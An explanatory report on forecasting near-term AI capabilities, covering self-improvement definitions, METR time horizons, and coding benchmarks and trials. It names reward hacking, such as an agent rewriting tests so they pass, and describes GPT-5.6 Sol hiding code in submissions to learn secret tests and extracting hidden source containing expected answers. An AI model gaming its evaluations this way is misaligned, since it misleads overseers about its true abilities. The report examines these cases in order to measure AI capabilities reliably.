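# Near-term AI capabilities in self-improvement, mathematical proof, multimodal input and long context: forecasts and evidence

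## What self-improvement, proof, multimodal input and long context mean

Many forecasts of what AI systems will be able to do in the next few months or years concern four capabilities. Self-improvement means changing software, up to and including the software and training of AI systems themselves. Proof means writing mathematical proofs, multimodal input means taking in images, sound, video and scientific data, and long context means working over very long inputs. These terms are imprecise, so two forecasters can use the same one, watch the same events and still disagree about who was right. This problem is worst for self-improvement, which covers at least four different things.

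### Models, agents and benchmarks

Nearly all the systems covered here are built around a language model, a program that continues text. It works in tokens, which are units of text or other data. In English text, a token averages about three quarters of a word. The word "the" is one token, while a long or rare word is split into several. The model computes how likely each possible next token is given the tokens so far, picks one of the likelier ones, adds it to the sequence and repeats. It can write a whole essay or computer program this way.

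A model's output depends on its weights, the billions of numbers (or more) that hold what it has learned. Training sets the weights. A training program feeds the model a passage of text, compares the model's prediction with the token that actually came next, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have made the right token more likely. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. In later rounds of training, the program adjusts the weights to make whole answers more likely if human raters preferred them or they passed an automatic check, such as code that ran correctly.

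Once a company releases a model, the weights normally stay fixed. A model given a firm's staff handbook can answer questions about it during that session, but it will have to process the handbook again in the next session unless someone has trained it on the handbook or other software has kept notes.

That other software is called the scaffold, or sometimes the harness. It is the ordinary code around a model that gives it tools, instructions and memory. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, includes in the scaffold standing instructions, tool definitions, stores of memories and skills, and rules for when to stop. A scaffold turns a model into an agent, which acts in steps and sees the result of each step before taking the next. If a button on a website stops working, a model alone can suggest a fix, but an agent can open the files, change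 a line, run the site's tests and try something else if one fails.

Researchers compare such systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. In SWE-bench, for example, a model gets a real open-source codebase and a real bug report, and succeeds if its change passes the project's own tests. In June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark reported in *When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, that models had gone from scores in the low single digits to saturating SWE-bench in two years. A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so high that it no longer distinguishes them. A model can also get a high score by cheating, or reward hacking, which means using a method the task's designers did not intend. For example, an agent told to make the tests pass might rewrite the tests.

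Another measure, the time horizon, is the length of task that an agent completes half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. An agent with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in ten minutes, but it will fail about half of such tasks. This measure also has a ceiling. METR, a nonprofit that runs the best-known test of this kind, measured Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, which was already near the limit of what METR's tasks could measure.

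### Four meanings of self-improvement

A cook who takes notes on each dinner and makes the next one better is improving without a teacher. For an AI system, "self-improvement" can refer to changes in quite different places.

One is the scaffold, which consists of text and code. An agent already has tools for editing both, so it can rewrite its own instructions, add a tool or save a procedure that worked. These changes can improve its results without changing the underlying model. They also accumulate across sessions, as Chen and colleagues point out, whereas a corrected answer is lost when the session ends.

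How far scaffold editing can go is less clear. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) models this mathematically. In the model, if the set of changes an agent could propose to its own code never grows, repeated self-editing levels off. But a new tool can enlarge the set, and then an agent whose weights never change can still improve in jumps, with setbacks in between. The model also assumes a ceiling on the quality that any scaffold within the agent's reach could deliver, and this ceiling depends on the weights. The paper assumes both the growth and the ceiling and does not measure either.

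Self-improvement can also mean that a model helps change its own weights or another model's. The model produces training material, such as problems with solutions, grades for answers and new tasks to attempt, and a training program uses it to update the weights. If the model grades wrong answers as right, training reinforces the mistakes. According to Chen and colleagues, self-training works where a program can check the answers, as in code and mathematics, and degrades where none can. Changed weights are also harder to inspect than a changed scaffold, because people can read an edited instruction but can't tell from a few billion altered numbers what the model will now do differently.

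In research automation, AI does part of the research behind its successor. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* of November 2026 describes agents that write and run code, fix research infrastructure and carry out experiments, while people still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. The part AI does can be large or small. Epoch AI divided the work of a frontier AI company into more than sixty tasks in six categories and rated each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. The meaning of a claim that AI does some percentage of a company's research depends on what the percentage counts. When Anthropic announced in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of its model research and development, "led" meant that Claude could complete most of a given task from a high-level prompt, under human supervision.

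In Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* (November 2026), Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, describes research automation as a recent case of an old pattern he calls weak recursion, in which a technology is an input to making more and better versions of itself. For example, Iron Age smiths used iron to make more iron, and railways carried the materials for laying more railway.

Ball contrasts it with strong recursion, where a technology plans and carries out the development of its own successor, and adds that as far as anyone knows this has never happened. In this closed loop, the most ambitious meaning of self-improvement, each AI system designs and trains the next, and people are not needed at any step. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research institute RAND, reports that no disclosed system sets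 its own research agenda or designs its own successors. Those two conditions are a reasonable test of whether the loop has closed. The finding covers only disclosed systems, however, and the paper also finds that the leading laboratories do not systematically report how much of their research AI does.

A loop is open or closed according to who approves the changes, whereas the other meanings concern what changes (the scaffold, the weights or the research). Chen and colleagues treat these as separate axes. On the approval axis, they distinguish a person reviewing every change, a person auditing the outcome while an automatic signal steers the changes, and no human involvement. In almost all the work they survey, a person audits the outcome. So an agent that edits its own scaffold overnight with no one checking runs a closed loop, but a small one that produces no successor. *How Could AI Eliminate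 Humanity?* (2026) points out that a loop could also run through many agents, automatic evaluators and data centres, rather than one AI rewriting itself. The gains of each cycle must add to the capacity for the next, and a growing share of AI labour does not by itself establish that.

### Why the laboratories disagree about the term

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI helps build better AI, which then helps build still better AI. This definition fits research automation and the closed loop equally well, and companies use the term for both. Some laboratories count any feedback from AI on model improvement as RSI, while others count only full autonomy, Huamani and Ortutay of the Associated Press reported in September 2026 (*Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, Los Angeles Times). Anthropic took the strict view in its June essay, writing "We are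 not there yet". Elon Musk said in March that each model at his company xAI already builds the next, though not yet without people.

Individual writers also sometimes use more than one definition. Clark, co-author of the Anthropic essay, distinguished in a newsletter that same month between a "maximalist" RSI, in which a system designs its own successor, and a "prosaic" one, in which laboratories' productivity begins to compound. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) collects both, along with definitions of related terms from about thirty other publications. Most of the terms appear once and never catch on.

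In *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly*, Lermen rejects the broad usage. Lermen argues that the phrase once meant an AI rewriting the algorithm it runs on, and that automated research is something else with different consequences, since current systems have no special insight into their own workings. The history of the phrase gives this some support. The earliest use in Cunningham's collection, by Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2007, is about an AI designed to understand and modify itself. But the idea is older than the phrase. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote of a machine that "could design even better machines", which doesn't require self-rewriting, and current usage has mostly followed Good.

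Lermen's point about consequences holds whichever terms are used. An AI that has to study other AIs from the outside, by experiment, needs computing power and time, much as a human researcher does. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) says that weak self-improvement loops that include people are arguably running already, but may fizzle out if evaluation methods cannot keep up. It adds that steps such as making better chips will not speed up without limit.

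A forecast on this subject is of little use without resolution criteria, the written rules for deciding whether it came true. For example, "recursive self-improvement by the end of 2027" has already come true under the broadest definition and may well fail under the strictest.

### Formal and informal proof

A mathematical proof is an argument that establishes a statement beyond doubt. An informal proof is written in ordinary mathematical prose and leaves small steps for the reader to fill in. For example, to prove that two even numbers always add up to an even number, a teacher might write that an even number is twice something, so the sum is twice one number plus twice another, which is twice their total. A formal proof is written in a language with rigid rules. The author must state exactly which numbers are in question, define "even" and justify every step, so that a computer program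 can check the whole proof. In current AI work that program is usually Lean. Machine translation from informal mathematics into a formal language is called autoformalisation.

A successful check shows that the proof establishes the statement as written, but that statement may not be the one the author intended. For example, someone who defines "even" incorrectly can end up with a valid proof about the wrong numbers.

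Proof also matters for self-improvement, because a system needs some signal of what counts as better in order to improve. Chen and colleagues rank these signals, with formal checkers at the top and a model's assessment of its own answers at the bottom. They observe that researchers have demonstrated stronger self-improvement with higher-ranked signals. A model can practise formal proof without a human marker, whereas informal proof needs an expert reader or a second model as judge, which may be wrong.

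### Long and multimodal input

The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can take into account at once. The instructions, the documents, the conversation so far and the answer being written must all fit in it. At three quarters of a word per token, a 90,000-word novel takes up about 120,000 tokens, so a window of a million tokens holds about eight such novels.

A model can accept a long input without using it well. A company can state the size of its model's context window in a product description, but only tests show how well the model uses the contents. A model that reliably finds one odd sentence in a long document may still fail to combine two facts from opposite ends of it, such as a letter and an invoice that contradict each other. When an agent's work outgrows the window, the scaffold can use compaction, which replaces earlier parts of the session with a shorter summary.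 The agent can then continue working, but without the details the summary left out.

Multimodal input is input other than text, such as images, sound, video or scientific data. For example, someone photographs the front panel of a broken boiler and asks what is wrong. The model converts the photograph into a form that it can process together with the words of the question. Generating pictures is a separate ability. A model can accept a photograph without interpreting all of it correctly, for example by describing the boiler very well but misreading the pressure gauge. Pictures and sound also take up room in the context window, so an hour of video is a long input as well as a visual one.

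### Four stages of a capability

"AI can do this" may mean that a system did it once or that an entire profession now works differently, so it helps to separate four stages.

1. Shown once. Some system has done the thing at least one time, and there is a record of how. The number of failed attempts may be unknown.
2. Reliable on tests. Systems succeed most of the time on a set of tasks that they had not met in training.
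3. Used in real work. People depend on the results for things that matter to them, and bear the cost when the results are wrong.
4. Changing the pace of a field. The field as a whole gets results faster than it would have without AI.

Each stage calls for its own evidence, and the last, a change of pace, is the hardest to establish because it requires an estimate of what would have happened otherwise. In coding, saturated benchmarks are evidence that models are reliable on tests, and Claude's authorship of more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026 is evidence of use in real work. Output per engineer could be evidence of a change of pace, but Anthropic warns that its eightfold rise in lines of code per engineer since 2024 almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

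The order is not strict. People will use an unreliable tool if its work is easy to check. For example, a program that writes correct code half the time is useful to anyone whose tests catch the errors in seconds. The same program would be dangerous in a job where mistakes stay hidden for years.

Ajeya Cotra's *Six Milestones for AI Automation* (2026), which Cunningham quotes, instead defines milestones by how far a sector could do without people. "Adequacy" is the first point at which AIs can just barely keep a sector going alone. "Parity" comes when removing the AIs would slow progress more than removing all the humans, and "supremacy" when removing the humans would raise productivity. A field's pace can change long before any of these. DNA sequencing machines greatly sped up genetics, for example, while laboratories still could not run without geneticists.

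## How forecasts of AI capabilities are made

Forecasters mostly use four methods. They extend trends in benchmark scores, project how much computing power and data developers will have, ask experts or the users of a forecasting website, or write a dated scenario of the future. Few published forecasts use only one method. "What will GPT-2030 look like?", written by the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt in June 2023, uses benchmark trends, computing projections and a forecasting website to describe a hypothetical system of 2030. Steinhardt gives the arithmetic, so readers can see which assumption each number depends on.

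### Extending a trend

Steinhardt wrote the forecast because AI kept surprising people. OpenAI's GPT-4 was better at coding and writing than many had expected, and an earlier model, Minerva, had surprised Steinhardt and many competitive forecasters with its mathematical ability. He attributes these surprises to people looking at the best current system and adding whatever improvement feels reasonable. He calls this a zeroth-order forecast, and thinks it comes out too low in a fast-moving field. A first-order forecast measures how fast AI has been improving and projects that rate forward, adjusting for anything likely to slow it down or speed it up.

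Suppose the best system can do tasks that take a person an hour, and that this length has doubled every six months. If that continues, the length will double four times in two years, reaching sixteen hours. Someone who didn't do the calculation might think three or four hours was a generous guess.

Benchmark scores are hard to extrapolate because they can't exceed 100%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of hard questions in subjects from chemistry to law, the best model scored 13.4% when the benchmark was released in early 2025. Google's Gemini 3.1 later led with 44.7%, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. Two more gains of that size would take the score past 100%. Instead, gains shrink as the benchmark saturates, and researchers write a harder one. There is no obvious way to convert points on the old test into points on the new one.

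A steady trend on a test can also give a misleading picture of how well models do real work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI, the research institute that published the test. None met the institute's standard for an employee, not even the two at the top of Epoch's index of benchmark results.

### Projecting computing power and data

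A forecaster can also start from the computing power developers will have. After developers train a model on a large cluster of chips, they can use the same chips, and so the same amount of computation, to run copies of it.

Steinhardt worked this out for GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020. The computation that trained it would pay for about 9 × 10¹¹ forward passes, where a forward pass is one run of the model that produces one token. At 1.33 tokens to a word, that makes about 6.8 × 10¹¹ words. Steinhardt puts human thinking at 380 words a minute, so a person would need about 1.8 × 10⁹ minutes to think that many words. A year has 525,600 minutes, which gives about 3,400 years. (These are years without sleep. Someone who works 2,000 hours a year would take more than four times as long.)

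Steinhardt estimated that copies of a 2030 model could do 1.8 million years of work at human speed, with a range from 400,000 to 10 million. A bigger model takes more computation to train and to run, by roughly the same factor, so the total depends mainly on how much data the developer trains it on, not on its size. He expected a shortage of human-written text to slow the growth of training data, and developers to make up some of the difference with other kinds of data and model-written text. His median guess was that models in 2030 would work at five times human speed, so 1.8 million copies would each finish a year of work in 2.4 months.

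By Steinhardt's rule, developers can also exchange k³ copies of a model for one copy that runs k² times faster. With k = 5, they exchange 125 copies for one that is 25 times faster, so the same chips produce a fifth as much in total. This may be worthwhile when each step of a job has to wait for the last one. A model that already ran at five times human speed would then run at 125 times human speed. Steinhardt gives the example of 360,000 agents that each do a year of work in three days. The total computation is the same as before, but finishing it in three days instead of 2.4 months takes 25 times as many chips running at once, which the forecast leaves out.

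The weakness of these estimates is that they measure words, not useful work. OpenAI had enough computing power for 3,400 years of GPT-3's output, but that did not yield 3,400 years of research. Steinhardt recognized this and warned against thinking of the 2030 system as a sped-up human, since it would be very good at some things and bad at others that people find easy.

Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?* (September 2025), which Google DeepMind commissioned, combines a projection of computing growth with benchmark trends. If current growth continues, the training clusters of 2030 will cost more than $100 billion and need gigawatts of power. A single training run could use about 10²⁹ arithmetic operations, thousands of times as many as GPT-4's. Epoch also examines what might stop this growth. It thinks public human-written text will last until at least 2027 and that developers can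 then use synthetic data. It considers electrical power unlikely to be a bottleneck before 2028. If AI companies' revenue kept growing at its recent rate, it would justify the spending.

Epoch forecasts AI capabilities by extending existing benchmark trends, rather than calculating them from computing power. It argues that scaling will probably continue, and that this is a reason to expect the benchmark trends to continue too. If they do, by 2030 AI will be able to write complex scientific software from a plain description, help mathematicians formalise sketches of proofs, and answer open-ended questions about laboratory protocols.

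Extrapolating from inputs such as computing power works only if the inputs keep growing and each increase keeps producing about the same improvement. The second assumption has already failed once, when progress sped up. According to the forum post *METR Time Horizons*, the computation used in AI training historically grew three- to fourfold a year, and the time horizon grew at about the same rate. In 2024 and 2025 the horizon grew about tenfold a year without a matching jump in computation. The post attributes this to companies finding a better use for their computing power in reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on tasks and training rewards its successes. It predicts that progress will slow again once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of that computing power. A projection based on computing power alone would have missed the speed-up and would also miss the predicted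 slowdown.

Epoch has less evidence for its forecasts of economic effects than for its forecasts of abilities. It expects AI to raise productivity within scientific tasks by 10–20%, based on an analogy with programming. Six of the seven programming studies it cites found gains of 20–70%. The seventh, arguably the most careful, found that AI slowed programmers down by 20%.

### Asking experts and forecasting platforms

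On a forecasting platform such as Metaculus, someone posts a question with criteria for resolving it, users enter their probabilities, and the site combines them into one forecast. Steinhardt used several of these forecasts. In 2023, for example, the median forecast on Metaculus was that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2028.

Experts and platform users have the same data as everyone else, so they tend to forecast by extrapolating trends and adjusting the result by judgement. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, describes one such forecast that looked wrong within two months. In January 2026 she predicted how long the best model's time horizon would be at the end of the year. The longest so far was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. The pace since 2019, a little under two doublings a year, implied somewhat less than 20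 hours by December. The pace seemed to have picked up, so she set her median above the trend, at 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40.

METR then measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. Even at the old pace, 12 hours in February would grow to more than 30 by the end of December. Cotra's judgement had moved the estimate in the right direction, but by too little. The size of the shortfall is uncertain because METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

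Forecasting platforms also need resolution criteria that leave little room for dispute. These are much easier to write for a benchmark score than for "AI does useful research", so the questions with clear forecasts are often about tests, and test results are an imperfect measure of how well AI does real work.

### Writing a dated scenario

A dated scenario describes a sequence of events, gives each a date and explains how one leads to the next. The best-known example is AI 2027, which the AI Futures Project published in 2025. In its fast version, AI would be able to complete software tasks that take people months by late 2026, and tasks that take them more than a year by the end of 2027. To write a scenario, the writers have to decide how developments affect each other, such as whether better coding agents speed up research enough to produce the next generation of AI sooner.

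A forecast that tells a step-by-step story becomes less likely to be right with each uncertain step it adds. If a story has five steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening given the ones before it, the whole story has only about a 33% chance, even though each step looks likely.

It can also be hard to tell whether a scenario is coming true. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compared AI 2027 with records of how AI performs on real work inside OpenAI and Google, and concluded that the scenario overestimated the length of tasks AI can handle by a factor of more than 100. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator Zvi looked instead at METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, and judged that events were several months ahead of the scenario. Both could be right, because AI 2027 predicts both task length and research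 speed, and one can be behind the scenario while the other is ahead.

### How METR fits a time horizon

Much of this argument is about the time horizon, which avoids some problems with percentage scores. It has no maximum in principle, and an hour means the same thing on an easy test as on a hard one.

METR describes the procedure in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It first finds out how long each task takes a person. For most tasks it pays skilled professionals to try, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average would. (The geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours.) Then it runs the AI agent on every task six times. Agents usually succeed on short tasks and fail on long ones, so METR fits a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near 1 to near 0, to the results.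 One way to write the curve is

P(h) = 1 / (1 + (h/H)^b)

Here P(h) is the chance of success on a task that takes a person h hours, H is the time horizon and b sets how steeply the curve falls. H is also called the 50% horizon, because the chance of success is one half when h equals H. The same curve gives an 80% horizon, the task length at which the chance is 80%. If b is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. That is about right for Claude Mythos Preview, which has an 80% horizon of about 4 hours on the chart that Naam reproduces and a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours.

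A 50% horizon describes average success across tasks of that length, and success on individual tasks varies widely. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR bases task lengths on the times of people who are new to the project, like a freelancer on the first day. Someone who already knows the code would often be much faster, so a two-hour METR task may take the person who would normally do it much less time.

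### How far apart two doubling times end up

The usual forecast assumes that the horizon doubles at regular intervals:

H(t) = H₀ × 2^((t − t₀)/d)

H₀ is the horizon at the starting date t₀, and d is the doubling time. Small differences in d matter a lot because their effects compound. Starting from five hours, the horizon after two years is as follows.

| Doubling time | Doublings in two years | Horizon after two years |
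|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 3.7 | 66 hours |
| 131 days | 5.6 | 238 hours |
| 89 days | 8.2 | about 1,500 hours |

In 40-hour weeks, that is less than two weeks of work, about six weeks, or about nine months.

All three doubling times come from METR (2026), which revised its estimates in January. The doubling time for the trend since 2019 stayed at 196 days, though METR kept the oldest models' earlier scores instead of retesting them. The doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for the trend since 2023, and from 109 to 89 for the trend since 2024. The choice of starting year affects the estimate more than the revision did, so forecasters can use the same data to support either a long or a short timeline.

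Some of the revision came from changes to the tasks. METR had expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228 and moved to new testing software. On the new set, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. Lower estimates for old models and higher ones for new models make the trend line steeper, though the models hadn't changed.

METR uses an exponential trend because it fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbolic curve, which reaches infinity at a fixed date. METR doesn't fit a curve that levels off, because it has seen no slowing, and the early part of such a curve looks exponential anyway. Forecasters therefore couldn't detect a ceiling from the data until progress got close to it.

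### Where the measurement breaks down

Errors in human task times affect estimates of doubling times less than estimates of the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times, including failed attempts, and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but an error that scales every human time equally moves the trend line up or down without changing its slope. At a doubling time of 131 days, a factor of 2.3 shifts the forecast date for reaching any given horizon by about five months. The analysis could not test whether METR had given its harder tasks to stronger people, which could also change the slope.

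A tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans also does not always add the same difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyses 228 tasks and 26 models and finds that difficulty barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best models' time horizons crossed this easier range between GPT-4, at about three and a half minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at an hour, which may explain some of the apparent speed-up since 2023.

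The January set had only 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just 5 of them. The forum post *How to game the METR plot* points out that one or two extra successes would noticeably lengthen a model's horizon, because only 14 tasks were in the range that mattered most for the models of the time. Most of those tasks were in cybersecurity and machine learning, which AI companies deliberately train for.

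Cheating then made the measurement much less reliable. In June 2026 METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one task the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out what the secret tests contained. In another it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a horizon of 11.3 hours. Excluding the attempts in which the model cheated gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours.

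The highest of these figures is about 24 times the lowest, a gap equal to about twenty months of progress at a doubling time of 131 days. METR doesn't consider any of them robust. It judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, based partly on other benchmark scores and partly on the long-term trend. This is a reasonable way to judge one model, but because METR relied on the trend, GPT-5.6 Sol can't be used as an independent check on it.

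METR's January tasks can only measure horizons up to 16 hours, so for models beyond that limit some forecasters now estimate the horizon from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Naam reports a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. Using a similar index from Anthropic, Benjamin Todd of the nonprofit 80,000 Hours estimated that the best public models could do tasks of 30 to 40 hours. But forecasters derived the conversion from models that METR could still measure, and nobody can directly check that it holds for stronger ones.

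METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), adds tasks that would take people far longer, along with more open-ended ones. METR also tested models on work that no program can mark, such as designing new AI evaluations, and its researchers scored the designs. The researchers found none of them useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting. But they rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", when models a year earlier had been clearly below it. The exponential growth continued on tasks that a program can check.

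Companies' own records are another check on forecasts. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents' success rate on real research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13% to 35%. The 50% horizon on this work is therefore probably only two or three hours, far below what METR's software tasks would suggest. But agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, so the horizon more than doubled in about seven months, at least as fast as METR's long-run trend. Naam finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon, which matters more when mistakes are serious, grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's chart would predict.

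## How coding agents change software

Much of the evidence about AI agents comes from programming, partly because a computer can check code by running it. Agents have become good at writing code that works. It is harder to measure how often a project's own programmers would accept that code, or how much more software gets finished with agents, and studies of these questions seem at first to contradict each other.

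### One change, step by step

SymPy, a Python mathematics library, once had a bug in `nthroot_mod`, a function that finds whole numbers whose nth power leaves a given remainder when divided by p. A user asked it for numbers whose fifth power leaves the same remainder as 289 when divided by 17. The function left out 0, which is an answer because 289 is 17 × 17 and so leaves a remainder of zero. The bug report later became a task in the benchmark SWE-bench Verified.

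An agent working on this task starts with the report, a copy of SymPy's code and the scaffold's standing instructions. The model's input doesn't yet include the code files, so the model usually begins by requesting a search for the function's name. The scaffold runs the search and adds the results to the input. The model then opens the relevant file, reads the function, and runs the example from the report to confirm that the 0 is missing. Simple tools are enough for this. One version of the agent in Snowflake's *Benchmarking Coding Agents at Scale* can only handle files, run commands and search code.

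Next the agent edits the function, adding a check for a remainder of zero, and runs SymPy's existing tests. Suppose one fails because the function is supposed to return either a single answer or a list of all of them, and the new lines always return a list. The model uses the error message to correct the edit, and the agent runs the tests again. This may happen many times. When the model signals that the work is finished, or the agent reaches a limit on time or cost, the agent submits a patch, a list of lines to remove and add. In a working team, the patch usually becomes a pull request, a proposed change that another programmer reviews before merging it into the shared code.

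### Where it goes wrong

The loop works because error messages show the model what to fix. It gives no protection against a mistake that never causes an error.

For example, the agent may misread the request, because people who write bug reports leave out whatever seems obvious to them. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin and so sees many of these failures, reports in *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) that models struggle to infer what users intend and to respect unstated constraints. More intelligent models do not necessarily do better. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator Zvi gives his impression that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but often has trouble working out what the user wanted. He also writes that most of the early feedback on the model was negative.

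A project's existing tests may also miss the bug, in which case they pass whether or not the agent has fixed it. Agents often write new tests, but an agent that has misunderstood the bug will write tests that check for the wrong behaviour. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes checking these tests by running them on the original code, where a useful test must fail because the bug is still there.

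Some changes are harder for agents to get right. Snowflake, a data company, built a benchmark from 65 pull requests that its engineers had merged, nearly all of them in a codebase with 17 million lines of code, not counting tests. Agents passed 80% of attempts at changes in Java alone, but only 55% of attempts at changes that also involved C++. The size of the codebase alone was not much of an obstacle, since the best agent solved 62 of the 65 tasks at least once in three tries.

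Code can pass every test and still be unacceptable to a maintainer, the person who decides what goes into a project. In one of Lu and colleagues' tasks, the agent must create a single function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent the first line of each long warning through the new function and printed the remaining lines directly. The user sees the same text either way. But if someone later changes the function to send warnings to a file, only the first line of each long warning will go to the file, and the rest will still appear on the screen.

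### How SWE-bench scored a fix

Each SWE-bench task has two sets of tests, which the agent never sees. One set fails on the original code and should pass after a correct fix. The other already passes and should keep passing, which catches fixes that break other code. The agent's fix must pass every test in both sets.

Many of the original SWE-bench tasks were faulty, so in 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them, three engineers to each task, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. By early 2026 progress on it had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out why, OpenAI examined 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that 59.4% of these problems had serious faults in the tests or the description.

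Some tests were too narrow. In one task, the hidden tests require a function named `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the bug report, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. Other tests were too broad, including those for the SymPy bug. The programmer who originally fixed it repaired three bugs in one pull request. The hidden tests cover all three, but the task describes only one, so models often made the requested fix and still failed.

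About 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, are faulty. A model that solved everything else would score about 84%, so the best models were already near the limit of what the benchmark could measure fairly. Yet GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. It had probably seen answers in training, since the code and its fixes are public. Every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce some of the original fixes or task descriptions. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's ID number, produced details of the fix, including line numbers.

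In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. It found some contamination in Pro too, but much less, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory. Lu and colleagues point out, however, that both benchmarks check whether code works, not whether it is well written. They also cite METR experiments in which models with high scores on such benchmarks often wrote patches that maintainers would not have accepted.

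### Would a maintainer merge it?

Cognition designed FrontierCode to measure this directly. For the first version, in June 2026, maintainers of 36 open-source projects helped write 150 tasks, spending more than 40 hours on each. A patch scores zero if it fails any blocker, a criterion that a maintainer would refuse the change for failing. A patch that passes every blocker earns a weighted score across all the criteria, including matters of style. Programs check some criteria, such as whether the patch touches files it should have left alone, and a language model judges others, such as readability. To avoid the `get_annotation` problem, another model can adapt the tests to the names the agent chose.

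In October Cognition replaced FrontierCode 1.1 with FrontierCode 2.0, in which the model solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines. The new version separates the leading models better. The six that Cognition compared scored between 47.0% and 54.6% on version 1.1 and between 23.9% and 45.5% on version 2.0.

Claude Fable 5.2 has since scored an average of 49.1%, up from 32.4% for Fable 5.1, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. The comparison there includes OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at 42.8%, but not the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. Since no patch can score more than 100%, at least 49.1% of Fable 5.2's attempts passed every blocker. The true share is probably higher, because an acceptable patch can still lose points for style.

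These scores are weaker evidence because Cognition sells a coding agent and keeps the benchmark's tasks private. This keeps the answers out of training data but makes the benchmark hard for outsiders to check. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* rates that version of the benchmark "Not enough info". Epoch rates SWE-bench Verified "Flawed".

### Trials with experienced developers

Benchmarks test agents working alone, but METR ran a randomised trial in 2025 to test whether AI helps experienced developers. Sixteen open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers and outside experts had predicted that AI would speed up the work. The developers thought AI was saving them roughly a fifth of their time, an overestimate of about 40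 percentage points.

METR started a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers, including 10 from the first, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less, but both confidence intervals include no effect. The more serious problem is that some developers and tasks were missing. Some people refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without it. One avoided submitting anything that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without, the kind of task that would have shown a large benefit. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged people.

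METR thinks the real speed-up is likely larger than it measured, and that developers now gain more from AI than they did in early 2025. Its trial is only weak evidence of the size of that increase.

### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer in June 2025 set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company paid for AI tools without limits on use. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

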